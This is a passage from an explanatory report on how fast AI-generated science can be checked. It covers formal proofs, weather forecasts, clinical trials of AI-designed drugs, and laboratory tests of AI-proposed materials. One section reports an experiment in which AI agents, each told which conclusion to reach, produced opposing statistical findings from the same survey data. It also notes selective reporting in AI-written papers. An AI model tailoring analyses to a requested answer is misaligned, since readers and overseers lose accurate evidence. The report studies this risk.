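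A long queue also strengthens the case for using each treatment early, because patients would otherwise wait longer for the ones that work. In the model of early approval, with moderate harm and a one-year delay in withdrawal, the break-even probability falls from 25% for a three-year wait to about 21% for a 30-year wait. Treatments with a 25% chance of working would then exceed the threshold, though most patients who took them would get no benefit. An overloaded regulator could have good reason to approve each drug even as the system as a whole produced less and less evidence about which ones work. Adding checking capacity would address the overload that causes this problem.

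That capacity may be hard to add. Tomašev and colleagues expect the cost of generating ideas to approach zero, which would "merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench" unless institutions change. Trials need volunteers, who are harder to recruit when a treatment is tailored to a small group of patients. Some checks also take a fixed amount of time. Researchers have to follow patients with chronic diseases for years, and testing a drought-resistant crop takes at least one growing season.

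One proposal is to rank ideas by cost, feasibility and likely value, then test the best in stages, first on a computer, then in small studies and finally at full scale. Automated laboratories could speed up some of the physical work, and AI could match patients to trials. But staging saves effort only if the early tests predict the later results, just as a surrogate endpoint is useful only if it predicts clinical benefit.

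### Fields where checking keeps pace

In mathematics, a computer can check some proofs far faster than people can read them. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The community that maintains Lean certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four criteria that the proof met:

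- The statement of the hypothesis was correct. Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library.
- The code compiled without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The code proved that exact statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof was valid. Several checking programs, including some from third parties, accepted it.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check, run with the help of Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Colleagues of Alpöge's posted a version of about 76,000 lines on 25 November, and Rubinstein's checks of it finished the next day. Explaining the proof to people is taking longer. A 265-page draft from 22 November still relied on 13 statements that it did not prove.

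Lean's false-positive rate is close to zero, so a pass is reliable even if only one attempted proof in a million is correct. People still have to make sure it checked the right statement. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for other sciences, in which an AI system states its assumptions, a researcher approves or rejects each one, and software checks the reasoning. For a cancer drug, one assumption might be that smaller tumours mean longer lives. The software could confirm that the conclusion follows from this assumption, but only patients' outcomes can show whether the assumption is true.

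Weather forecasts come with no proof to check, but forecasters can soon compare them with the actual weather. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) describes a forecasting model trained on data up to 30 June 2026 and tested in near real time from 1 July to 11 August. In the first week of each forecast, its predictions of conditions in the upper atmosphere were about 10% better on average than those of a leading European AI model. The paper cautions that six weeks is a fairly small sample.

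Longer-range forecasts take longer to check, but still only weeks. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) describes a competition in which teams submit weekly forecasts of conditions three and four weeks ahead, and the organisers name winners each season.

Fast checks make provisional use much safer. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the US National Hurricane Center began using a Google DeepMind model in its official forecasts in 2025, and that by the end of that season the model was among the best at predicting a storm's path and strength. In October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while the DeepMind model correctly predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle. About a week after the storm, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models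 are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reported how rival AI models had done.

Checking also keeps up with new weather forecasts because each extra forecast takes almost no extra work to test. A forecast doesn't change the storm, so forecasters can use one storm to test every model at once. Each new drug, by contrast, needs its own trial and patients.

### Can AI speed up checking too?

Several researchers argued in 2026 that AI agents are producing scientific claims faster than anyone can verify them. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, calls this the verification gap. The length of tasks that AI agents can complete has doubled every four to seven months. Mo calculates that the gap could grow 250-fold to 30,000-fold if that trend continues for five years and human capacity to check stays constant.

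This is a weak forecast, because longer tasks don't necessarily produce proportionally more claims to check, and people can use AI to check them. Mo's remedies are more convincing. Software would log everything an agent does, automated checks would cover all results, and people would inspect random samples and anything suspicious. Only high-stakes claims would get a full human review. Logs matter because earlier research on two AI systems found errors, such as selective reporting, that were easy to miss in the finished papers.

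A fixed-size random sample becomes less informative as output grows. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) considers a reviewer who checks five claims in each AI-written document. Half the documents are sound, and the rest contain two false claims each. If each document has 10 claims, one that passes has an 82% chance of being sound. With 80 claims, the chance is only 53%, compared with 50% before the check. To keep it at 80% or higher, the reviewer would have to check 40 of the 80 claims. The model assumes that claims are chosen at random and that the reviewer never makes a mistake. A reviewer who knows which claims matter most could do better.

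Checks of existing data can also be too flexible. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two AI agents data from the same US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Using defensible methods, the first agent found a highly significant link (p = 0.0006) and the second found no significant link (p = 0.855).

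The two agents' estimates conflict less than their headline conclusions. The first agent estimated a decrease of 0.0045 points on a depression scale for each extra unit of vitamin D. That falls within the second agent's confidence interval of −0.0050 to 0.0060, so the second analysis had not ruled out the first agent's small effect. The experiment shows what agents can do when told which answer to find, but it doesn't measure how often they would do it otherwise. Still, a reader who saw only one of the analyses could easily get the wrong impression.

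Fa and Culjak want AI agents to spend their effort trying to disprove a claim before anyone publishes it. Such attempts were once expensive, but agents can now make many of them at almost no cost. Fa and Culjak cite POPPER, an AI system that tested hypotheses about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in much less time. But POPPER works only with existing data and can't run new physical experiments.

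*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) makes a broader case for optimism, arguing that even where physical experiments remain slow, AI can compare earlier results with competing hypotheses and help researchers design a more informative next experiment. Fewer experiments might then settle the same question.

Even a mediocre AI check could greatly reduce false positives. Suppose an AI check screens the 10,000 candidates, of which 2% work, before the original test. It passes 80% of those that work and 20% of those that don't, leaving 160 good candidates and 1,960 bad ones. The original test then passes 128 good and 98 bad. The chance that a passing candidate works rises from 25% to 57%, and researchers run the original test only 2,120 times instead of 10,000. However, the AI check also rejects 32 good candidates that the original test would have passed.

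This benefit depends on the screen's errors being independent of the test's, and on the screen being able to recognise the AI generator's mistakes. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) warns that agreement among AI models is not independent verification. Two models that learned from the same misleading surrogate might both favour the same useless drug. Researchers could measure the problem by fully testing random samples of both the candidates the screen accepts and those it rejects. If about the same share work in both groups, the screen is no better than discarding candidates at random.

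## Clinical trials of AI-designed drugs

Clinical trials have begun to show whether AI raises or lowers the share of drug candidates that work, but the record is short. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered or AI-designed drug as of 18 November 2026. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill awaiting an FDA decision. Rentosertib, for a fatal lung disease, entered phase 3 in September 2026. Several other candidates have failed.

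### What counts as AI-designed

AI can choose a drug's target (usually a protein in the body that the drug acts on), design the molecule, or predict how the molecule will behave. Companies call a drug "AI-discovered" if AI did any of these, and there is no agreed standard for how much of the work AI must do. The three most advanced candidates differ a good deal in how AI was used.

| Drug | Condition | Who found the target | How AI helped with the drug |
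| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | AI | Generative AI designed the molecule |
| Zasocitinib (Nimbus, then Takeda) | Psoriasis | Already known | Machine learning and physics-based simulation assessed more than 13,000 compounds |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Already known | AI "optimized" an antibody to bind tightly and last longer in the body |

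The people behind zasocitinib disagree about whether to label it an AI drug. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020. Nimbus's chief executive, Keiper (2023), had described the company's design process as a "computational powerhouse". Graham Heap, who leads the programme at Takeda, told Dermatology Times that AI could "massively increase" the number of compounds researchers design and screen. BioSpace called the drug "designed with AI".

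Which trial counts as the first also depends on how an AI-designed drug is defined. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced its rentosertib study as the world's first phase 3 trial of a "generative AI-driven innovative drug". By then, zasocitinib had finished two phase 3 trials, and Generate Biomedicines had been giving GB-0895 to patients in phase 3 since January.

What a clinical trial shows about AI depends on which step AI performed. A trial of a drug with a familiar target tests whether computers can help design a good molecule. If AI chose the target, the trial also tests whether that choice reflects something true about the disease.

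### Rentosertib for lung fibrosis

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs until patients can no longer breathe properly. Half of them die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the scarring but don't reverse it.

Insilico's AI analysed data from patients' tissue and picked out the protein TNIK, which one of the trial's lead investigators says nobody had linked to fibrosis before. Generative AI then proposed molecules to block it. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that finding the drug candidate took 18 months, and that the first human tests ended 30 months after the search for a target began.

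The phase 2a trial randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Patients could continue their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety.

| | Placebo | 30 mg once a day | 30 mg twice a day | 60 mg once a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 17 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Any adverse event | 70.6% | 72.2% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Patients with a serious adverse event | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

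The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the most air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. The results improved with the dose. Capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) in patients taking 60 mg a day and fell by 20.3 mL (−116.1 to 75.6) in those taking placebo. The difference is about 119 mL, with a confidence interval of roughly −10 to 250 mL calculated from the two reported intervals, so the drug may work well, but chance could also explain the result.

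In groups this small, one patient can substantially change the average. When Insilico Medicine first released results in November 2024, Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements* reported an average decline of 62.3 mL in the placebo group, which made the drug's advantage 161 mL. A single doubtful reading may explain why the placebo average later changed to −20.3 mL. Insilico later described an extra analysis that left out one placebo patient whose lung capacity had differed by more than 600 mL between two visits before treatment. If that patient had an apparent gain of about 650 mL, the average would be −20.3 mL for all 17 placebo patients and −62.3 mL for the other 16.

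The most favorable result, a gain of 187.8 mL, came from patients on the top dose who took no standard lung drugs (Buntz, 2025, *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*). A conference report, *ERS Congress 2025*, gives a gain of 188 mL for "the treatment group" without mentioning that this was a subgroup.

Blood tests provide some supporting evidence. Levels of several proteins involved in scarring fell in patients on the top dose, as they should if blocking TNIK works, and these changes correlated with the improvements in lung capacity. But only 67% of patients on that dose (12 of 18) completed the course, compared with 88% of those on placebo. Seven patients in the trial stopped treatment because of liver injury or dysfunction, and four of them were also taking nintedanib, a standard drug for the disease. The researchers judged that treatment rarely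 caused serious side effects and that these were about equally common in each group. Insilico says all side effects cleared up once patients stopped the drug.

Lung capacity is a stand-in for survival. *The future of clinical trials in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* cites an analysis of 1,819 patients in ten trials, in which each 2.5% relative decline over three months went with a 15% higher risk of death. The analysis shows only a patient-level link, like the one between tumour shrinkage and survival. An older review, *The role of pirfenidone in the treatment of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, called lung capacity a validated marker of the disease's progress but "not a proven surrogate for mortality". Researchers use it because they consider survival trials infeasible in this disease. Lung capacity probably also has some value in its own right, since patients who lose it can do less.

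The phase 3 trial won't measure survival as its main outcome either. Respiratory Therapy reports that the trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China, give them rentosertib or a placebo once a day for 52 weeks, and compare how fast their lung capacity declines. This should fix the worst weaknesses of the earlier trial, which was small and short. It won't show how well the drug works in other populations, though *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes plans for a 12-week American trial with 60 patients.

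A recent trial of another drug for the same disease shows why a neat dose pattern in 71 patients needs checking. In *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026), about 1,255 people took admilparant or a placebo for a year. The lower dose significantly slowed the loss of lung capacity. The higher dose also slowed it, but the effect was not statistically significant.

Rentosertib's phase 3 trial is expected to have its main results in October 2029, according to its registry entry. Many people who have the disease now will have died by then, which is the best argument for letting them try the drug sooner. In the earlier model of early approval, the expected benefit equals the expected harm when a drug has a 25% chance of working, assuming moderate harm, a three-year trial and a one-year delay in withdrawal. The FDA's usual pass rate for phase 3 is 25% to 30%, so an average drug at this stage would be just worth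 the risk. The case for rentosertib is probably weaker, because its target is unproven and the liver injuries suggest more than moderate harm. Twelve weeks of data from 18 patients on the top dose are too little to outweigh those concerns.

### Zasocitinib for psoriasis

Psoriasis is an immune disease that causes inflamed, scaly patches of skin. Zasocitinib treats it by blocking TYK2, a protein that helps pass on immune signals. Doctors already knew this could work because Sotyktu, a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that blocks the same protein, had been on the market since 2022.

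Zasocitinib was meant to block TYK2 more completely than Sotyktu does. Takeda's modelling, which Heap described in Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, predicted about 91% inhibition over a day, compared with 24% for Sotyktu at its usual dose. The trials then assessed patients' skin after 16 weeks.

| Outcome at week 16 | Zasocitinib | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear or almost clear skin, in two phase 3 trials | 69% to 71% | 11% to 13% on placebo |
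| Completely clear skin, in a head-to-head trial | 35% | 14% on Sotyktu |

The prediction was right about which drug would do better, although the difference in patients' results was smaller than the difference in predicted inhibition. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA is giving Takeda's drug a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027.

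Drugs are much easier to test in psoriasis than in lung fibrosis. Clear skin is a clinical endpoint that patients can see and feel, so there is no question of whether it predicts a benefit. It also appears within months and seldom happens without treatment. A trial with 20 patients in each group would almost always detect a difference as large as 70% versus 12%. The nearly 3,000 patients in Takeda's phase 3 programme were more useful for finding side effects, but even a programme that large can't show what happens to people who take an immune drug for decades.

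If the FDA approves zasocitinib, supporters of AI can fairly say that computers helped produce a better drug than the existing one. But the approval would be weak evidence for loosening oversight of AI-designed drugs, because zasocitinib went through the ordinary checks, and the decisive check took only 16 weeks.

### Candidates that failed

The failures include drugs from several of the best-known AI companies.

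| Drug | Company | Condition | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSP-1181 | Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Stopped after phase 1, despite a good safety record |
| EXS-21546 | Exscientia | Cancer | Discontinued |
| BEN-2293 | BenevolentAI | Dermatitis | Failed in phase 2a |
| VRG50635 | Verge Genomics | ALS | Did not get past an early-stage trial |
| SGR-2921 | Schrödinger | Leukaemia | Halted in August 2025 after two deaths linked to treatment |

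Bilodeau (2026) describes the Verge case in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, and IntuitionLabs describes the Schrödinger one. Khairil, Benny and colleagues (2026) also discuss Recursion's REC-994 in *AI in Drug Discovery* as one of the field's clinical setbacks.

BEN-2293 is a useful comparison with zasocitinib because both target skin diseases, where results appear quickly. BEN-2293 didn't work, and the quick results let BenevolentAI find that out before many people had taken the drug.

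*Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* points out that companies sometimes drop drugs because of competition or a change in business strategy, so the end of DSP-1181 is weak evidence about the molecule itself. The deaths of patients taking SGR-2921 are a more direct warning that computational design doesn't guarantee safety. Schrödinger, like Nimbus, relies heavily on physics-based simulation, so a tally of AI-designed drugs should either count zasocitinib as a success and SGR-2921 as a failure, or leave out both.

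### Success rates by phase

The most commonly quoted figures come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues for Boston Consulting Group. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 biotechnology companies built around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered human trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* gives the counts behind their percentages. The table compares these figures with the FDA's general figures and with industry benchmarks for neurology and psychiatry from *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025).

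| Share that passed | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-discovered drugs, 2024 analysis | 21 of 24 (88%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | No record yet |
| All drugs, FDA | About 70% | About 33% | 25% to 30% |
| Neurology and psychiatry drugs | 48% | 29% | 51% |

AI-discovered drugs succeeded more often than other drugs in phase 1, but the size of their advantage depends on the comparison. Their success rate was 18 percentage points above the FDA's figure and about twice as far above the historical norm of roughly 50% that ProMarket cites. In phase 2, they did about as well as other drugs.

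*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, including whether people tolerate it and how long it stays in the body. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. AI may therefore be good at designing molecules that do well in Phase 1 without yet being better at finding targets that matter in disease.

The samples are too small to establish even that. The 95% confidence interval for the phase 1 rate runs from about 68% to 97%, which just includes the FDA's usual 70%. For phase 2 it runs from 12% to 74%, which is consistent with AI making drugs far worse or far better. The phase 2 rate also depends on which drugs count as AI-designed. If one of the four that passed were not counted, the rate would drop from 40% to 33%, the FDA's figure for all drugs.

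The sample may also be unrepresentative. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the argument that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. That would raise the phase 1 success rate whether or not AI helped. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that many outcomes came from the companies' own announcements, and companies have more reason to publicise a success than a failure. In 2023, 67 of the 75 drugs were still in trials, and as with accelerated approvals, the cases resolved first may differ from the rest.

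No larger count of the same kind seems to have replaced this analysis, and reviews published as late as September and October 2026 still rely on it. In a June 2026 review, Khairil and colleagues put the chance that an AI-assisted drug entering trials wins approval at about 8% to 12%, roughly the industry's usual range. That figure has to be an estimate, because no AI-discovered drug has been approved yet.

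If the 2024 counts are taken at face value, 35% of AI-discovered drugs get through the first two phases, compared with 23% of all drugs in the FDA's figures. If the AI-discovered drugs then passed phase 3 at the usual rate, nine to eleven of every 100 that entered trials would succeed, instead of six or seven. ProMarket reports that Boston Consulting Group also concluded that the net effect is positive but modest. There is no sign here that AI has filled trials with worse drugs, one of the possibilities in the earlier models, or that it has raised quality enough to justify relaxing the tests.

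AI's clearest effect so far has been to speed up discovery. Insilico says its 22 candidates from 2021 to 2024 took an average of 12 to 18 months to be ready for formal preclinical testing, instead of the usual two and a half to four years. According to Pearlman, Bruce Booth, a venture capitalist who believes in AI drug discovery, worries that the resulting "drug abundance" will make the industry's productivity problems worse.

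The clinical record is also out of date as a measure of AI. Chemists identified zasocitinib in 2020, and most drugs in the 2024 analysis came from systems much weaker than those of late 2026. Newer systems may choose better targets. Companies may also use them to attempt harder diseases, which would lower the success rate even if the technology had improved. The next results from large trials will still be for older designs. GB-0895's main results are due in late 2028 or early 2029, and rentosertib's several months later.

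## Laboratory checks of AI-proposed materials

Materials are quicker to check than most drugs. A chemist can mix powders, heat them and X-ray the product within days. But AI systems propose so many materials that most have passed only a computational check.

### Distance from the convex hull

The calculation tests whether a crystal's atoms could reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds. Researchers estimate the energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the equations of quantum mechanics. They report the energies in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom, relative to the pure elements.

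Suppose two elements, A and B, form one known compound, AB, with an energy of −400 meV per atom. An AI model now proposes A₃B. Its four atoms could instead form one unit of AB and leave two atoms of A over, with an average energy of:

(2 × 0 + 2 × −400) / 4 = −200 meV per atom

If A₃B has an energy of −230 meV per atom, splitting up would require energy, so the compound counts as stable. If its energy is −150 meV per atom, it could release 50 meV per atom by splitting up. On a graph of energy against composition, the convex hull is the line that joins the lowest-energy compounds, and in this second case A₃B lies 50 meV per atom above it.

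A material's stability verdict can change when someone thinks of another competing compound. If a later search finds A₂B at −320 meV per atom, the atoms of A₃B could form one unit of A₂B and one spare atom of A, averaging −240 meV per atom. The version of A₃B at −230 meV per atom, which had looked stable, would then be 10 meV per atom above the hull.

*Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (Pires, Cavignac and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical error of standard DFT energies at tens of meV per atom, about as large as the margin by which most compounds are stable. It adds that many compounds chemists have made lie above the computed hull.

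Even if the calculated energy is correct, chemists may not be able to make the compound. The calculation assumes a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero, but chemists usually make inorganic compounds in furnaces, where heat favours disorder and similar elements may share the same positions at random. Pires and colleagues built an AI agent that rejected SrSnS₂, a possible solar-cell material, for this reason. The best synthesis of SrSnS₂ would release only 6 meV per atom, so the furnace would most likely produce a disordered alloy.

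*A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025) tested the hull as a predictor of what chemists can make. Accepting everything within 50 meV of the hull included 80% of the compounds that chemists had already made. But only 53% of the accepted compounds had been made, though some of the others may be possible to make. The hull can also miss familiar substances. One database lists 21 forms of silica within 10 meV of the hull, but not cristobalite, a common form.

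A compound on the hull may also be useless, short-lived, dangerous or already known. Databases omit many compounds that chemists reported long ago. Some stable crystals react with air or water, and predicting this takes a separate calculation. Asbestos is a stable mineral, but its fibres damage the lungs, which can't be predicted from its energy.

### GNoME's 2.2 million structures

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced GNoME, an AI system that filters candidate crystals and passes the promising ones to density functional theory (DFT) calculations. It produced 2.2 million structures, of which 380,000 were predicted to be stable, according to Berkeley Lab, which runs the Materials Project database. The 2.2 million figure counts every structure predicted to be more stable than the previously known compounds. Most of them were no longer predicted to be stable once they were also compared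 with one another, according to a copy of the GNoME paper on Ready Tensor.

Outside laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures GNoME predicted, according to Google DeepMind (2023). This is good evidence that GNoME can predict real compounds. But it doesn't give a success rate, because the count leaves out failed attempts and chemists have probably never tried to make most of the other structures.

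In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found that more than 41,000 of GNoME's 384,870 stable entries, about 11%, contained radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which few manufacturers could use. They also picked ten entries at random and matched every one to a crystal structure already on record. In most cases, GNoME had assigned similar elements to separate positions, although a real crystal would probably mix them. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful.

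Ten entries are a small sample, and some of them could still be new compounds, because compounds with matching structures can contain different elements. Cheetham and Seshadri themselves called one of the predictions impressive. Their point about utility is harder to answer, because chemists usually call a compound a material only once it has shown some use, and GNoME had selected for stability.

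The problem extends beyond AI. In *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026) grouped 167,500 experimental records by structural similarity. When experimenters reported a new formula, it fell into an existing group 83% of the time. Computed proposals were further from these groups, and those in Alexandria, a large database built on density functional theory, were further away than those from GNoME or Microsoft's generative AI model MatterGen. A proposal far from anything known could be a real novelty or a mistake, and only an experiment can determine which.

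### The A-Lab and its critics

The A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley, was meant to run those experiments. AI models chose recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products by X-ray diffraction. When a recipe failed, the system chose another. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles characteristic of its structure, so software can test a proposed structure by calculating its diffraction pattern and fitting it to the measured one.

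Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went back to the X-ray patterns and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They examined 36 that the A-Lab had classed as full successes and found at least one error in 35 of them:

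- in 18 cases, the proposed structure fitted the pattern very poorly
- in 8, the team had fitted a different structure from the one predicted
- in 24, nothing showed that the elements were ordered as predicted, and a disordered version was already known
- in 3, the compound was correctly identified but already on record

In one example, Mg₃NiO₄, the predicted structure had magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which would produce extra peaks in the X-ray pattern. Those peaks were missing, so Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had made a mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides that chemists have studied for years. Five other products were probably compounds related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

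The A-Lab team replied with a second, manual analysis, which outside reviewers assessed. In the 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues confirmed 36 compounds and judged four inconclusive. They dropped another because it had been in the training data by mistake. The total is now 36 of 57, though these are not the same 36 compounds that the critics examined. The team also wrote that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

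The two sides still disagree about what counts as a success. The A-Lab team accepts a disordered version of a target, because the database can represent only ordered crystals. Leeman and colleagues answer that if order is all that separates a prediction from a known compound, someone has to prove that the material is ordered. They worked from digitised images of the published patterns, so some of their own fits may be wrong, but the A-Lab team largely conceded their main point in its correction. The A-Lab showed that robots can make many compounds from a computed list without help, but not that they had discovered any.

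A failed synthesis is weak evidence that a compound can't exist. Only 30% of the team's 353 recipes worked, and targets further below the hull were not clearly easier to make. Eleven of the 17 missed targets involved slow reactions, and the team later made two of these by regrinding the powder and heating it to a higher temperature.

### How many predicted compounds form

Two later tests used stricter criteria for success. Prein and colleagues trained an AI model to score how likely it is that a compound can be made, applied it to 4.4 million computed structures, and tried to make 24 of the best candidates. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles and couldn't be analysed. Seven of the other 16 matched the target, but most of these were already known. The one wholly new structure seems to be a form of Y₂MnFeO₆ that made up 3.3% of its sample.

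The most careful test is *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers chose 34 compounds on or near the convex hull, meaning they were calculated to be stable or nearly stable, from three large databases that hold both conventional and AI-assisted calculations. They melted the elements together with an electric arc. Six compounds formed an ordered structure that at least one database had predicted, and two formed a different ordered structure. Most of the rest were disordered or separated into several substances.

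| Test | Targets tried | Formed | New to science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Szymanski and colleagues, as corrected | 57 | 36, including disordered versions | None, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Prein and colleagues | 24 | 7 | 1, plus 1 new structure for a known compound |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3, plus 1 new structure for a known composition |

These rates depend heavily on which compounds a team tries. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from one well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15 sulphides and selenides. Their own results suggest a better filter. Eleven of the 34 targets were below the hull in one database, had a low predicted risk of disorder, and would hold their shape when their atoms vibrated. Eight of these formed, and none of the other 23 did. The researchers derived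 this filter from the same 34 compounds, so it needs testing on others, but it requires no new DFT calculations. The hull alone was unreliable, since 14 of the 31 targets listed in more than one database were below it in one and above it in another.

Neither Prein's team nor Di Gianluca's tested whether the compounds were useful, and evidence on properties is more limited. MatterGen's developers used it to generate candidate crystals with a target stiffness of 200 gigapascals, made one of them, and measured 169. The result was fairly close to the target, but the compound was not new. Di Gianluca and colleagues note that chemists had made the same disordered form in 1971.

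A newer version of the A-Lab measures a useful property on every sample. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide Spinel*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search for solids that conduct lithium ions and could improve batteries. Across 352 samples, the number that were both reasonably pure and good conductors rose from one of the agents' first 75 proposals (1.33%) to four of their last 75 (5.33%), an increase that chance could easily explain. The agents were also directed to unexplored chemistry, where a low success rate is to be expected.

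Far more AI-proposed materials still succeed in calculations than in the laboratory. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven AI models searched for electrical insulators that could carry heat out of stacked computer chips. Every model found new candidates by calculation, but only one candidate had a plausible way to make it. The company is trying to make the candidates in its own laboratory.

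Automated laboratories have made each experiment less laborious, but they can test only a small fraction of the proposed materials. At the original A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, one such laboratory would need about 310 years to try GNoME's 380,000 stable structures. In the newer A-Lab, robots take about 76 minutes to prepare and process a sample, but each heating cycle lasts 21 hours on average. More furnaces would help, but better AI can do little to speed up a reaction. The backlog keeps growing, and the Alexandria database now holds more than 400 million candidate structures.

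Laboratories have also had to bring back human review. In *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), a later study from the A-Lab, software made the first identification from the X-ray pattern, and human experts then evaluated that identification. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) goes further and recommends confirming ambiguous results with an independent kind of measurement. Pires and colleagues point out that verifying a synthesis often takes weeks of work.

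### Who checks a material before use

No US agency has to confirm that a new material works before a company sells it. Buyers usually test that themselves, though some products, such as aircraft and medical devices, have their own regulators. The main general check, under the Toxic Substances Control Act, is for harm. A company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it makes or imports a chemical that is not on the agency's inventory. Since Congress amended the law in 2016, production can't start until the EPA has decided whether the chemical poses a risk. The agency can clear the chemical, restrict it, require tests or prohibit it, and the decision often takes much longer than 90 days.

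The EPA has far less evidence about a new chemical than regulators have about a new drug. The law requires companies to submit the safety data they have, but it doesn't require a standard set of tests beforehand. The EPA often fills the gaps with computer models and data on similar chemicals. These are surrogates too, and they are likely to be least reliable for compounds unlike existing ones.

Some materials avoid the full review. Small amounts for research are exempt, so a laboratory can try thousands of compounds without notifying anyone. A chemical made at up to 10,000 kilograms a year can qualify for a 30-day review. The EPA treats metal alloys as mixtures, so a new alloy of familiar metals generally needs no notice.

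In September 2025 the EPA announced that it would prioritize new chemicals for data centres and their components. An insulator like those sought in *Material Discovery Bench* might qualify. The policy moves some chemicals up the queue without changing the legal standard, though other chemicals may wait longer.

GenX shows how a substitute chemical can go wrong even after review. The chemical company DuPont developed it to replace PFOA, a toxic and extremely persistent chemical used to make non-stick coatings. The EPA reviewed GenX and allowed its production in 2009, on condition that the company capture 99% of it from waste water and air emissions. In 2017 residents of Wilmington, North Carolina, which is downstream of the factory, learned that GenX was in their drinking water. Some of it had come from a different process at the same site, which had released GenX as a by-product for decades.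 The 2009 conditions did not cover that process.

Animal studies linked GenX to liver damage and tumours. In 2021 the EPA set the daily dose it considered safe at 3 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, down from the 20 it had set for PFOA five years earlier. The agency has since concluded that PFOA is far more dangerous than it had thought, so replacing PFOA with GenX may still have reduced the harm. But nobody knew that in 2009, and GenX, like PFOA, hardly breaks down in the environment.

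Mistakes about materials do their harm at a different stage from mistakes about drugs. A drug that fails in a trial may already have injured patients, while a failed synthesis wastes some powder and a day in a furnace. Laboratories can therefore try AI's proposals at success rates that would be unacceptable in a clinic. Once a material is in wide use, however, a mistake can be worse than one about a drug, because patients can stop taking a withdrawn drug but a company can't recall a persistent chemical from a river. As in the earlier model of early approval, a material that could do serious harm that nobody can end should be used only when its safety is nearly certain. Less caution is needed for a solid sealed inside a battery that the manufacturer later collects, because it is much easier to take back than a chemical released in factory waste water.

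## Field tests of AI-proposed policies

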